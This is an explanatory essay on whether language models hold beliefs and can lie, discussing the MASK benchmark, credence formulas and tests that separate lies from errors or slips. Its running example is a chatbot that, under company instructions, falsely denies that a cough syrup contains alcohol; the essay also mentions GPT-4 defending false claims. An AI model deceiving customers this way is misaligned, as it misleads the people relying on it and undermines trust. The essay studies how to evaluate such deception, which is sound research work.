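If language models have no beliefs, they cannot lie in MASK's sense. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, explain why some models may lack them. A false belief is defective, but there is nothing wrong with falsely imagining oneself as head chef of a French restaurant. In a model trained only to continue text, the function of internal states is to predict text. A false representation that helps with this is not defective, so it isn't a belief.

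Hofweber and colleagues argue that if human raters reward truthful replies during further training, truth can become part of what the model's internal states should achieve, and those states may then be beliefs. Since developers train chatbots this way, the argument leaves room for a chatbot to lie. However, raters reward what they think is true, and they may be mistaken.

*Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* (Hase, Kozareva and colleagues, 2021) makes a more practical case for saying that models have beliefs, based on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's remarks about raccoons. We predict a raccoon's behaviour by reasoning as if it had beliefs, whatever we call the information inside it. If the same reasoning predicts what a language model does, that is a good reason to use the word. Beliefs should also fit together, so a model that accepts that vipers are vertebrates should accept that vipers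 have brains. The small models that Hase and colleagues tested often failed such checks, and answered paraphrases of the same question consistently less than 70% of the time.

Hofweber and colleagues also propose a way to measure how strongly a model believes a proposition p. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and add up the probabilities of all replies that agree, as(p), and all that disagree, ds(p). The strength of belief, or credence, is

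$$cr(p) = \frac{as(p)}{as(p) + ds(p)}$$

One way to measure a model's credence in an answer is by how often it gives that answer, so a model that says yes in 85% of replies and no in 15% has a credence of 0.85 in "yes". This doesn't work for a model that can lie, because it measures only the belief that the model reveals. It would also make an honesty test circular. If the evaluator takes the belief to be whichever of "yes" and "no" is more probable, and the statement to be the greedy one-word reply to the same question, the two always match. The evaluator needs separate questions to establish the belief.

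### Belief as a hidden variable

Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, don't treat any single reply as the belief. They gave models 500 cases in each of three areas and asked for 16 responses per case, all at temperature 1. In the medical cases, for example, a model had to estimate the probability that a patient had kidney disease, decide whether to test for it, and accept or refuse bets on it. They then checked whether one hidden number z, between 0 and 1, could explain all 16 responses. For yes-or-no decision j, they assumed that

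$$\ln\frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{no})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \ln\frac{z}{1-z}$$

where α sets how readily the model says yes and β sets how closely its decision follows z.

For the most capable models, a z estimated from some of the responses correctly predicted the order of the others in about 80% to 95% of comparisons. Weaker models did much worse. In the best models, asking for a probability once recovered over 90% of this predictive power, which supports asking directly about belief.

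The formula also shows why the 85% in the cough syrup case can't be read as the chatbot's degree of belief. If α is 0 and β is 1, the model says yes in 85% of replies when z is 0.85. If β is 4 instead, it says yes just as often when z is only 0.61. In the strongest models, decisions came closer to following a fixed threshold, so a moderate belief could produce nearly unanimous replies.

In a further experiment with two models, Smolin and Wilder had each model reason about a case five times, then sampled several probability estimates after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation between estimates for the same case came from differences in the reasoning. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to ascribe different beliefs to separate runs of the same model. They acknowledge that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models believe anything.

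### A lie, an error or a slip

The chatbot's false denials could be errors, lies, or something like slips of the tongue. An error in the ordinary sense comes from a false belief, and the chatbot's answers to the neutral questions suggest that its belief is true. But if it reasons before answering, it may reach the wrong conclusion in one run. Its "no" in that run would then match its conclusion, and an evaluator who attributes beliefs to single runs should call the denial an honest error.

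A denial is more like a lie if the reasoning includes both the fact that the syrup contains alcohol and a plan to hide this to make a sale. It is more like a slip if the reasoning includes that fact but the reply contradicts it for no apparent reason. However, many providers hide the reasoning, and some models answer without any.

In that case, the evaluator can compare how often the denials occur under the company's instructions and under neutral ones. A slip should be about equally common under both. In the cough syrup case, the denials almost disappear without the company's instructions, so something in those instructions probably causes them. The cause may be pressure to sell, but long or confusing instructions could have the same effect. To check, the evaluator could try instructions of similar length that give the chatbot no reason to hide the alcohol.

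Another test is whether the model can correct itself. People who say "left" when they mean "right" usually notice, or recognise the mistake as soon as someone points it out. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes a test in which the model is asked "Are you sure?" after a false statement, to see whether it stands by it. A model that immediately corrects itself behaves more like someone who misspoke than a model that repeats the false statement does.

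This question needs a control, since some models change a correct answer when a user doubts it. If the chatbot withdraws 90% of its denials but only 5% of its correct answers, it is distinguishing between them. If it withdraws both equally often, the question shows only that the chatbot readily changes its answers when doubted.

The false reply also becomes part of the context for the next one, so a model may defend a claim it would reject in a new session, as GPT-4 did with most of its false claims about prime numbers. People can usually correct a slip while still remembering what they said.

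Later recognising a statement as false doesn't rule out a lie either. After GPT-4o replied to the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues asked it whether its earlier statement was true, using a question designed to remove the pressure. Its answers agreed with the benchmark's verdict of honest or lying in 83.6% of cases. So GPT-4o could often identify its false statements, but a liar could too once the reason to lie was gone.

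The comparison with a slip has a deeper problem. A person who slips intends to say one word and says another, but a model that answers in one token without reasoning may have no intended word before the random draw, only probabilities of 0.85 and 0.15.

The denials are false, and they contradict the answer the model gives to neutral questions. Calling them lies also requires evidence of a purpose, such as a purpose stated in the reasoning, or denials that appear only when the chatbot has a reason to deceive.

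### What an honesty claim should state

Anyone who claims that a model is honest, or that it lied, should define what counts as the model's answer. They should also report the model version, the date, the full prompt if available, the temperature and any cut-offs. If the provider hides some of these, the claim is about the product as it was on that date.

A claim about a model's honesty should explain how the evaluator established the model's belief, including which questions were asked, how many times they were repeated and how inconsistent or evasive replies were treated. MASK's honesty score is one minus the share of lies, so having no consistent belief scores the same as telling the truth. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting the shares of honest, lying, evasive and no-belief results separately.

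A benchmark score also needs a margin of error based on the number of questions. *A Controlled Study of Decoding-Time Truthfulness Methods on Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) found that even the full set of 817 TruthfulQA questions was too small to reliably detect a difference of two percentage points. Having the model criticise its own answers seemed to add 12 points on 100 questions, but added only 3.1 on the full set. For MASK's private set of 500 examples, Scale Labs groups models by statistical significance instead of ranking them by raw score.

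For a single question, the claim should give the number of replies, the share that contradict the belief, and how stable that share is across days and paraphrases. A report on the cough syrup might read as follows, with invented results:

> On 5 October, we asked the chatbot in 1,000 new sessions, at the product's default settings, whether the syrup contains alcohol. It falsely said no in 150 replies (15%, 95% interval 13% to 17%). The share was between 12% and 18% for each of four paraphrases of the question, and 14% when we repeated the test a week later. Without the company's instructions, the same model said no in 4 of 1,000 replies. When we asked "Are you sure?", the chatbot withdrew 120 of the 150 denials and 31 of the 850 correct answers. We did not have access to its reasoning.

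This supports the claim that the chatbot gives a false answer to about one customer in seven and that the company's instructions are probably responsible, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot lies. A single screenshot can show that the chatbot gave a false answer once, but not how often it does so or what the model believes.
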